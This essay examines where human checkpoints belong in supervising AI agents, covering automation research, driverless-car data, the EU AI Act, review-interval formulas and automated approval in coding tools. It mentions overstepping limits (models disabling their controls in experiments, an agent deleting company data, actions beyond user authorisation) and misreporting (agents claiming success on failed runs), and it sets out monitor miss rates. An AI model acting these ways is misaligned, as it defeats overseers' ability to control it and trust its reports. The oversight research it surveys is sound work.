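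They end with a false alarm from 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for human control, but the people involved had much more information than someone looking at an approval prompt, because they could consult a second, independent source. The computers had also only reported an attack, and people still decided how to respond.

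### A ban on machines that choose their own goals

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous system differently, as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. An agent that runs its own code all day could therefore not count as fully autonomous, as long as it sticks to the goal someone gave it.

Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments, and the one about goals adds most to the case. A system that replaces its assigned goal with a harmful one becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. As evidence, they cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models, when strongly nudged to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls on them. Adewumi and colleagues also refuse to put a time limit on the ban, because some of their arguments, such as the one about lost jobs, would hold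 however good the technology became.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what led it to an answer. Adewumi and colleagues treat this as a reason to keep people in charge, but it also counts against relying on supervisors, because it leaves them with less information for judging the model's work.

They may also draw the line too high. They write that autonomous weapons could pose an existential threat with only the middle level of autonomy, at which a system adapts to its surroundings but doesn't set objectives. In that case, the weapon is so dangerous because it lacks oversight, and it doesn't need to choose its own goals. Their weakest evidence is a count of AI incidents in the news, which rose from below 100 to over 600 starting in February 2023. The use of AI grew enormously in the same period, and the count doesn't measure how autonomous the systems were.

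### When could removing the supervisor help?

If the agent and its job stay the same, removing a supervisor can reduce harm only if the supervisor was causing some. A developer who catches 5% of dangerous actions and has no other effect still makes the system slightly safer. For partial autonomy to be more dangerous, something else has to differ:

- The supervisor may make mistaken corrections.
- Engineers may leave out an automatic stop because they expect a person to step in, as at Knight Capital.
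- A company may allow full autonomy only for a better system or an easier job.

The last of these can make harm rise and then fall. Suppose the shop's developer uses three agents over several years and watches each one less closely than the one before because it needs help less often.

| Agent | Jobs that need a rescue | Share the developer catches | Jobs that end in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable, closely watched | 1 in 100 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
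| Better, loosely watched | 1 in 500 | 40% | 1 in 833 |
| Much better, unwatched | 1 in 2,000 | 0% | 1 in 2,000 |

The second agent makes a fifth as many dangerous mistakes as the first but does more harm, because the developer now misses most of them. The third does the least harm, even with nobody watching, because it is a better agent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that full autonomy is safest, and watching the third agent would still reduce the harm a little.

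### What watching does to the watcher

Engineers have had the warning in the middle row for decades. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that when a computer takes over the routine work of running a chemical plant or similar process, the operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate. This usually means watching the computer and taking over when it fails.

Operators lose skill when they don't practice. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring, an expert may perform like an inexperienced operator. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. A developer who has written no code for two years could have the same trouble fixing a broken checkout page. Bainbridge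 also worried that early automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

Operators also need time to understand the current situation. In manually run plants, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly starts without that knowledge. A developer is in a similar position when an agent asks for approval after 200 steps the developer hasn't followed.

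People are also bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for no more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to contain.

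Even a perfectly alert operator can't reliably judge whether a computer's decisions are right if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than people. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". The operator can check only whether a decision looks acceptable, and developers probably review much of an agent's work the same way.

Bainbridge wanted better training and closer collaboration between people and computers, not the removal of people. She noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely get to practice. *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* points out that even when the operator is removed, people remain part of the system and their mistakes can still affect it. An AI agent with no supervisor, for example, still depends on whoever chose its permissions.

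### A boundary between advice and action

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the discount job, these could be collecting the relevant orders, working out why the code applies twice, deciding on a fix and installing it. The degree of automation can differ between stages, so an agent could do all of the diagnosis and none of the repair.

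The main attempt to measure automation's effect on people is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Three of its four researchers later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). DOA stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the hypothesis that more automation helps while it works and makes things worse when it fails.

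The experiments used many different tasks and scales, so the meta-analysis compared rankings. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, from 1 (perfect agreement) to −1 (exact opposites).

| Measure | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
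| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

People with more automation did better on ordinary work and found it less tiring, but they knew less about what was going on and did worse when they had to take over. The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation for analyzing information with automation for choosing actions. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for ordinary work and −0.90 for work after a failure. This may be because choosing an action forces people to keep track of the situation.

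This boundary is the closest thing to a threshold in research on supervision, and it falls well short of full autonomy. Nearly all coding agents in use have crossed it, including those that pick a fix and ask the developer to approve it. If the result applies to them, having a person approve the agent's choices loses much of the benefit of human oversight.

But the evidence for the boundary is weak. The researchers looked for it after they had seen the main results. None of the six experiments measured harm, and only a few measured what happened after a failure. A correlation of −0.90 means that performance dropped consistently, but it doesn't show by how much, because a rank correlation treats a fall from 90% to 89% the same as a fall from 90% to 20%.

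Other experiments give the boundary mixed support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while pilots either kept or gave up the decision to fire. Pilots who kept it responded faster to a separate monitoring task, which fits the idea that choosing an action keeps people alert. But people can also depend on automation that only directs their attention. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports that people in simulated air traffic control relied too much on highlighting that marked aircraft at risk of conflict. When the highlighting failed along with the more advanced automation, they were worse at noticing the failure.

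### Nuclear operators who did not fit the pattern

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and most of the tasks were fairly simple. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, instead tested licensed crews on realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator, with different degrees of automation. Contrary to the lumberjack effect, the crews' awareness of the situation rose with automation, and neither their workload nor their handling of failures changed as predicted. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued, following Perrow, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make laboratory results a poor guide to them.

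Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The failure was a valve that wouldn't close. The automation that helped the crews with their procedures kept working, so nobody had to manage without it.
- The test of awareness asked which measurements were important, which an expert may know without knowing their current values.
- The operators' own ratings did match the prediction, since they reported feeling more out of touch with more automation.
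- Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference.
- The study didn't measure routine performance, so it tested only half of the trade-off.

The objections about awareness and sample size are the strongest, because a small study with an indirect measure can easily miss a moderate effect.

The objection about the valve is weaker, because automation in real plants often has to cope with faulty equipment, just as an agent may get bad data from a broken tool. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds in real workplaces.

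A developer supervising an agent resembles both groups. Like the nuclear crews, developers are experts, but few have trained to handle an agent's failure, and most have other work to do while it runs. Macnamara (2026) notes that early research on people's excessive trust in machines used simple systems that always gave the same output for the same input. AI, by contrast, adapts to its input and often imitates an expert, so people may be especially inclined to trust it even when it is less accurate than a person.

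### Cars with a watching driver and cars without one

Driving is the best-known case of partial and full autonomy existing side by side. Many new cars can steer, brake and keep their distance while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Driverless taxis, such as those of the US company Waymo, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed how supervision can fail. An Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such errors, had been looking at a phone.

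One crash can't show how often drivers stop watching the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, but others did not. Findings also differed on whether partial automation changes drivers' mental workload.

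Crash figures look better for driverless cars than for partially automated ones. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 that covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The second figure is less certain because such crashes are rare. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation reduces crashes.

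Waymo's study does not show that driverless cars are safer than partly automated ones, because it compared Waymo's cars with ordinary human drivers, not with drivers using partial automation. Comparing the crash rates of the two kinds of automation directly could also mislead, because they mostly operate on different roads. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on highways and four in cities. A partly automated car that prevents no crashes but does 90% of its driving on highways would have 1.3 crashes per million miles. A driverless taxi that halves the crash rate but drives only in cities would have two, so it would look more dangerous even though it prevents crashes and the partly automated car does not.

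Waymo's cars also carry more sensors than most private cars, stay within areas the company has mapped, and return to a depot for maintenance. Partly automated cars belong to private owners, who may maintain them badly and can switch the automation on in conditions it handles poorly.

US reporting rules also distort the comparison. Operators of driverless cars must report many minor crashes, while makers of partly automated cars must report only more serious ones, and only if the automation was on shortly before the impact. A manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the car transmits data or somebody complains. The rules also don't require companies to report how many miles their cars drove with the automation on, a figure needed to calculate crash rates.

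The driving figures are evidence against the idea that risk rises at every step of autonomy, at least across different products. They don't refute Mitchell and colleagues' case for a ban, because a taxi that can't write and run new code would probably not be fully autonomous by their definition. A driverless taxi is also limited to where the company allows it to go, and it can usually deal with a situation it can't handle by stopping. A coding agent with the password to a live database has no such limits unless someone imposes them.

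### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight without banning full autonomy. Article 14 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure, so an agent fixing a discount code would not normally fall under it. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

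- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to suit a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so it doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes closest to that for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

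The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Unlike simpler rules, Article 14 doesn't let a company comply just by putting a person in front of a screen. But it's harder to check whether oversight is effective than whether there is an approval button. People may still miss errors that the design lets them notice, and being aware of overreliance may not prevent it.

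### A fixed limit or a judgment of context?

Anthropic objects to laws that prescribe how people must supervise agents. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes its view that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic would rather ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in. Its *Trustworthy agents* describes one alternative, in which the user reviews and approves the agent's whole plan before it starts and can still interrupt later.

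Anthropic sells agents, so it would gain from looser rules, but the low catch rates for approval prompts support its objection. Its alternative also has problems. Monitoring a reliable agent is the task that Bainbridge thought people could not do for long, and some errors leave no time to react. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's data in nine seconds. Approving a plan wouldn't have helped much either, because the agent improvised the deletion in response to a problem that came up during the job.

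A fixed limit has two advantages. First, an inspector can check fairly easily whether a system runs its own code without permission, whereas judging the context of each deployment takes expertise and can lead to disputes. Second, a limit can protect against disasters whose probability nobody knows. Suppose full autonomy would save an industry $2 million a year but carries some chance of a $10 billion loss. It is worth having only if that chance is below 1 in 5,000 per year. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, the industry would need about 15,000 years without a disaster.

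This argument assumes that supervision prevents the disaster. If supervisors would prevent only 5% of such disasters, requiring supervision is worth the $2 million only if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 250 per year. A ban on full autonomy that leaves tired people clicking through prompts could cost nearly as much as one that ensures effective supervision, and prevent very little. It might even do harm if companies left out automatic safeguards because a supervisor was present.

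*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, proposes a middle option between a ban and a free choice, in which an independent body would issue autonomy certificates. Each certificate would describe how an agent behaves, so that other developers and agents know what to expect from it. A certificate could account for differences that a single limit ignores, but its value would depend on how well the body tested the agent.

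On present evidence, the case for a universal ban at a particular level of autonomy is weak. The two proposed bans set the line at different levels, and research on supervision finds that the main change in human performance occurs well below both. The case for banning particular uses is much stronger when a single failure could be catastrophic, as with weapons. Bainbridge suggested a test for such uses in 1983. When failures happen too fast for people to respond, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system, even if a person will supervise it.

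## Where should checkpoints be placed?

Some errors do all their damage at once, so a checkpoint has to come before them. Others, such as a wrong rounding rule that the agent keeps building on, do damage slowly, and the harm depends on how soon somebody checks.

### How often to review

Suppose the agent fixing the discount code makes an error with probability ε at each step, and each error does d dollars of damage at every later step until a review finds it. A review costs c dollars, mostly in the developer's time, and finds every error. If the developer reviews the work every n steps, an error stands for n/2 steps on average. Damage then averages εdn/2 per step, and reviews cost c/n per step. A longer interval raises the first and lowers the second, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

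n = √(2c/(εd))

If an agent errs on 1 in 1,000 steps, each error does $10 of damage per step until the next review, and each review costs $5, the best interval between reviews is about 32 steps. Reviews and expected damage then each cost about 16 cents per step. The developer doesn't have to hit this interval exactly, since reviewing every 16 or every 64 steps raises the total cost by only 25%. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so an agent that errs a quarter as often can go twice as long between reviews.

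Without reviews, this kind of damage grows with the square of the run's length. With regular reviews, it grows in proportion to both the run's length and the interval between reviews, so there is no threshold in either the length or the interval.

Engineers have long faced the same trade-off in deciding how often to save a computation's state. Each save takes time, but a crash destroys all the work since the last one. Young's rule of 1974 sets the time between saves at roughly √(2μC), where μ is the average time between failures and C is the time a save takes. This is the formula above with 1/μ in place of ε and each minute of lost work counted as a loss of one minute. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) also finds that the least time is wasted when the time spent saving equals the expected time lost to errors.

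Young's rule assumes that failures are rare and equally likely at all times, so *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) recommends it only as a starting point for experiments. It should be treated the same way when scheduling reviews of an agent's work. If the hazard rate rises during a run, later reviews should be closer together. Reviews also don't undo errors. A computer can resume from a state saved before a crash, but somebody has to repair the error that a review finds.

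### When reviewers miss errors

Now suppose each review finds a standing error with probability q, independently of earlier reviews. It then takes 1/q reviews on average to find the error. The first comes after n/2 steps on average and each later one after another n, so the error stands for n(1/q − 1/2) steps. The best interval becomes

n = √(c/(εd(1/q − 1/2)))

| Share of errors each review finds | Best interval | Reviews and damage per 100 steps |
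|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 steps | $32 |
| 60% | 21 steps | $48 |
| 13.6% | 9 steps | $117 |
| 5% | 5 steps | $197 |

The lower rows show that poor detection requires more frequent reviews, but more reviews may make detection worse. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a 17% catch rate, the formula gives an interval of about ten steps between reviews, so a developer would reach the fiftieth review after about 500 steps. If the catch rate then fell to 5%, the interval would shrink to five steps, which would tire the developer further.

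Better reviews can be cheaper than more frequent ones. A $20 review that finds 60% of errors is worth doing every 41 steps, for a total cost of $97 per 100 steps, compared with $117 for $5 reviews that find 13.6%. In short runs, weak reviews may not be worth doing. A 200-step run without any review would cause about $200 of expected damage, while $5 reviews every five steps would cost $200 before counting any damage from errors they missed.

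It is optimistic to assume that reviews are independent. A developer who has misunderstood how the shop rounds prices will miss the same error at every review, however the checkpoints are spaced.

If errors can cause further errors, the interval between reviews does have a threshold. Suppose each uncorrected error has a 2% chance per step of causing another. Over n steps the number of errors grows by a factor of 1.02ⁿ, and a review then removes a share q of them. The number of errors falls from one review to the next only if (1 − q) × 1.02ⁿ is below 1. If reviews catch 60% of errors, the developer can wait up to 46 steps between them. If they catch 13.6%, the limit is seven steps, so errors would multiply at the nine-step interval that looked best.

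### Before an action that cannot be undone

A review has to come before any action that could delete the only copy of the order records. A mistaken deletion does all its damage in one step, so periodic reviews can't protect the records, and even a review at the next step would be too late.

Let p be the chance that the action is a mistake and L the loss if it is. A review that catches mistakes with probability q prevents p × L × q of expected loss, so it is worth doing when

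p × L × q > c

If a review costs $5 and the chance of a mistake is 0.1%, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes is worth the cost only when the possible loss is above about $37,000. At a catch rate of 89%, the cut-off falls to about $5,600. For an automated check that has the same 89% catch rate but costs one cent, it is about $11.

This is a sharp rule, but harm doesn't jump at the cut-off. At a catch rate of 13.6%, an action that could lose $36,000 goes unreviewed, and its expected harm is $36. An action that could lose $38,000 is reviewed. The review costs $5 and leaves $33 of expected harm, for a total of $38. The total barely changes, even though the right decision switches to review. A company can therefore have a firm rule about which actions need approval without claiming that harm has a threshold there.

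In operations research, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) and White (1966) found a similar result for factory production lines on which items can pick up defects at several stages. The cheapest plan is to inspect either every item at a stage or none. The deletion example shows why. If a mistake would cost $50,000, each review by the 13.6% reviewer costs $5 and prevents $6.80 of expected loss. Reviewing half of these actions would bring only half the gain, so the developer should review them all. If a mistake would cost $20,000, each review prevents only $2.72, so the developer should review none.

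The result fails if reviewers tire. Suppose an agent wants to take 100 actions, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake that loses $50,000, and the developer catches 17% of mistakes in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that. Each early review prevents $8.50 of expected loss, but each later one prevents only $2.50. If a review costs more than $2.50 but less than $8.50, the developer should review exactly 50 of the actions, even though all 100 are equally dangerous.

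### What a checkpoint can stop in time

The table shows when an attentive reviewer could first stop each of three errors in a 200-step version of the discount job.

| Checkpoint | The agent misunderstands the discount | It writes a wrong line at step 40 | It deletes the order records at step 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the plan | Before any work | Never | Only if the deletion is in the plan |
| Before every change | At the first edit | Before the edit | Before the deletion |
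| Every 32 steps | At step 32 | At step 64 | Too late, at step 96 |
| At the end | At step 200 | At step 200 | Too late, at step 200 |
| When the agent asks | Only if it has doubts | Only if it has doubts | Only if it has doubts |

A checkpoint before every change looks best in the table only because the table leaves out the time and effort reviews take and assumes that the reviewer stays attentive. The bottom half of the table would also change if the agent's changes were held back until review. With the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, changes to local files don't take effect until the user accepts them, so even a review at the end comes before the deletion.

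### Partway through or only at the end

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether checks in the middle of a task save time. They first watched eight people use three real agents. Participants usually looked at the final result and, if something was wrong, searched the history from the beginning, told the agent how to fix the first bad step, and waited while it redid everything after that. Seven of the eight disliked being able to check only at the end.

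Their model places checkpoints to minimize the expected time for this routine. It resembles the interval formula, with time in place of money, but each step can have its own accuracy and checking time. In one simulated task, steps 6 to 9 were less reliable than the rest, and the model placed more checks there.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with a single check at the end and once with checks placed partway through according to the model. With the model's checks, the average time fell 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to consider.

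The benefit of checking partway through depended on when the agent went wrong. People finished about 29% faster if the error came early and 2% faster if it came in the middle. They took 4.5% longer if it came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing.

Every task in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of such runs would be error-free, and extra checks would only make those runs slower. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore probably be smaller than 13.5%.

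More accurate agents also need fewer checks. In simulations of a 16-step task, the model's schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less per step, and a single check at the end when it was right 99% of the time. Even at 99%, about 15% of runs would contain an error. One check is still enough because the model counts only time, and occasionally redoing a few steps takes less time than checking often. But irreversible actions can't be redone, and Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

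A fixed interval can also interrupt the agent in the middle of a change, when the work is hard to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all of its changes together. In the discount job, the user could review the new price calculation along with its tests, whether that unit took 25 steps or 40.

Making automated checks more frequent helps less. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) had a model check an agent's work either when the agent tried to stop or every five steps. It compared an ordinary checking model with one using a method meant to make it less likely to agree with the agent.

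| Check | Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | Website tasks (VisualWebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 45.0 |
| Ordinary, at the end | 23.4 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary, every five steps | 24.3 | 46.9 |
| Improved, at the end | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| Improved, every five steps | 26.5 | 54.9 |

Checking every five steps added 0.8 to 1.6 points. On website tasks, the improved method added about eight points at either frequency, so the quality of the check mattered far more than its timing. These scores don't measure harm, but frequent checks may be more valuable when an agent can do damage partway through a task. The gain from them was slightly larger on desktop tasks, where an agent can delete files.

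Reviewers also learn less from a single check at the end as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, describes this pattern throughout the research it covers. When a test fails after 2,000 steps, there are many more places to look for the cause than when it fails after 20.

### Approving the plan

Reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and it happens before the agent has done any work. The coding agent Devin has one checkpoint at the plan and another when it submits the finished changes, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them.

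*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct comparison. In the study, 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized that a decision was needed.

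Plan approval therefore seems to work by preventing errors, and it doesn't replace a check during the run. In the discount job, a developer reading the plan can see that the agent has misunderstood which customers get the discount, but can't tell from "update the price calculation" that the agent will write a wrong line at step 40.

Developers already combine several kinds of checkpoint. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set up agents in advance to avoid particular mistakes, revised plans with them, steered them during the run and reviewed the finished work. Some of this looks more like good software engineering than supervision. For example, a developer who removes the database password from the project before starting the agent prevents an error that later checkpoints would otherwise have to catch.

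### Checking only some actions

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined agents handling airline and retail customers in the τ-Bench benchmark. Only 14% to 18% of the agents' steps changed anything, such as canceling a booking or issuing a refund, and the rest only gathered information. The study compared runs with successful ones and counted the extra or missing steps of each kind. Each extra or missing step that changed something cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the kind of customer, compared with 1% to 19% for steps that only gathered information.

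Part of this gap is built into the benchmark, which scores a run mainly by the final state of a database. An extra refund will usually fail the task by definition because it changes the database, which an extra search can't do. The finding still supports checking the steps that change something, because those are also the steps that can do lasting damage.

Cuadron and colleagues asked the user to confirm only these steps, or about one turn in six. Together with reminders of the rules and a tidier history, this raised one model's success rate on airline tasks by a relative 28%. But the user was simulated and couldn't get tired. A real developer prompted every six steps would see 50 prompts in about 300 steps, and Anthropic's testers were missing nearly everything by their 50th prompt. If 0.8% of steps are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, asking only about those would produce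 two or three prompts in 300 steps.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the check to the action's impact. Simple navigation may need only a log and a check afterward, while payments, deletions and permission changes generally need a preview or explicit approval.

An approval must also apply to what the agent does. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that merges its own code into a project. The paper's design records the evidence the developer reviewed and enforces the developer's decision at the moment of the merge. If the code changes after the developer approves it, the approval should no longer count.

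#### Which signal should trigger a check?

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that took 20 actions per run, with several rules for deciding which actions to check. An action could run directly, get an automated check, run in a sandbox first or go to a person. All the rules in the table used the same amount of computing for checks.

| What the rule considers | Runs with a serious harmful error | Actions sent to a person |
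|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Size of the consequences | 4.38% | 13.8% |
| Chance times consequences | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| Chance times consequences, minus the cost of each check | 7.02% | 8.7% |

Without any checks, 32.76% of runs had a serious error. A rule based only on the chance of an error did worst of the four, because it treats a search and a bank transfer alike if they are equally likely to be wrong. The last rule, which follows the same logic as the cut-off above, had serious errors in more runs than the rule before it but sent about 30% fewer actions to a person. When Zhang and colleagues limited the last rule to automated checks, whether or not an action could be undone, serious errors rose to 15.53% of runs.

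The same study also tested a budget for total risk in each run. This raised the share of runs with a serious error to 11.82%, because a run that had used up its budget sent even low-risk actions for checking. Checkpoints meant to prevent harm should therefore depend on what the next action could do, not on how much risk has built up so far.

In their simulation, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a person's approval removes 96% of errors. They state that they assumed the effectiveness of each check and did not measure it. If reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers, the rules that send the most actions to people would lose much of their advantage.

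#### Does the pause help, or the judgment?

Any check gives the agent a second chance, which might help even if the check is worthless. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested this with JevAct. Before the agent changes anything, a program checks the facts it can calculate, such as dates and amounts, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. If something looks wrong, the agent gets an explanation and may try again.

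In one trial of 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the full system raised the success rate from 50% to 72%. With only the calculated checks, it rose to 68%, and with only the model's questions, to 57%. It stayed at 50% when the system questioned every change once without judging it, so for this agent the improvement came from the judgment rather than the pause. But with another agent, gpt-oss-120b, rechecking every change worked as well as the full system.

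JevAct also checks whether an agent is giving up too soon. On telephone support tasks, where this was a common failure, all eight agents did better with JevAct on. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts at 81% of tasks, up from 40%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 75% to 83%. The gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may not carry over to real customers.

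Written rules also miss some incorrect actions. Of 101 incorrect actions, 42 passed all of JevAct's questions because the questions covered the company's policy but not the customer's request. Similarly, a check on the discount job could confirm that the agent is allowed to edit prices and still accept the wrong price.

Even simpler checks can catch malformed actions. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) found that checking a command's syntax and whether the program exists caught half of all errors with no false alarms. A version that refused when unsure caught 95.8%, with false alarms on 7.0% of correct commands. These checks add almost no overhead, but they can still let through a well-formed command that deletes the order records.

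### Automated approval in coding agents

Automated approval lowers the cost of each review, which makes it worthwhile to review many more actions. The design of Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, sorts actions into three tiers:

- **Actions that change nothing**, such as reading and searching files, go ahead without review, as do some specific commands the user has allowed.
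- **Edits inside the project folder** also go ahead, because the user can review them in version control.
- **Everything else**, including most commands and any change outside the project, goes to a model that decides whether to allow it.

The tiers follow the cut-off rule fairly closely. Anthropic checks only actions that might do significant lasting damage.

The third tier has two stages. A fast filter tends to block borderline actions, and a slower model then rechecks whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees, and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized.

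| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In the later experiment with professional testers, the automated check missed 11% of dangerous commands.

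Adding the second stage leads to more misses but far fewer interruptions, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the possible loss. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each false alarm wastes $1. Using both stages is cheaper if a dangerous action would cost less than about $780, and using the fast filter alone is cheaper above that. A company could reasonably use both stages for ordinary commands and the fast filter alone for anything that touches a live database.

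Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% produces many false alarms when danger is rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, reviewing 100,000 actions would produce 83 correct blocks and about 400 mistaken ones. Sending every block to the user would bring back the fatigue that auto mode is meant to prevent. Instead, the agent gets the reason for the block and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there.

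*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar system at Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool. Lists of allowed commands and a sandbox handle most actions, and a model reviews the rest, more leniently when the stakes are lower. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and here too the agent first gets a chance to find another way. About 7% of conversations have at least one interruption. Earlier controls had blocked roughly 40% of actions at some business customers.

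These figures come from Cursor itself, and they measure convenience. Cursor doesn't report how many dangerous actions its system misses, so we can't tell whether the system rarely interrupts people because it identifies dangerous actions accurately or because it allows too many of them.

### When the agent asks for help

An agent could also decide when to stop and ask. Checkpoints would then fall where the work is uncertain, and a developer who saw fewer harmless prompts might read each one more carefully. But the agent has to recognize that something may be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent products, they saw agents pause only when they couldn't continue, for example because they lacked a login, and never to ask whether their work so far was right.

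Agents are also poor at reporting failure afterward. In tests of agents that operate a computer, *CURA* (2026) found that 90% of failed runs ended with a claim of success, and none ended with the agent declaring failure. A separate check refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks without refusing any possible ones, so it may be easier to recognize an impossible task at the start than a failed one at the end.

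Explicit permission to stop seems to make agents safer. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* tested 12 models in simulated situations with risky tools and reports that agents act more safely when they can quit if they lack confidence. Quitting can prevent harm even when nobody is available to answer a question, but it leaves the job unfinished.

Neither asking nor quitting helps when the agent is confident and wrong. Suppose an agent asks before 30% of its dangerous actions, and the developer refuses 60% of those requests. That stops 18% of dangerous actions, only slightly more than Anthropic's testers did. The developer never sees the 70% that the agent doesn't ask about, so those actions still need a check that doesn't depend on the agent being unsure.
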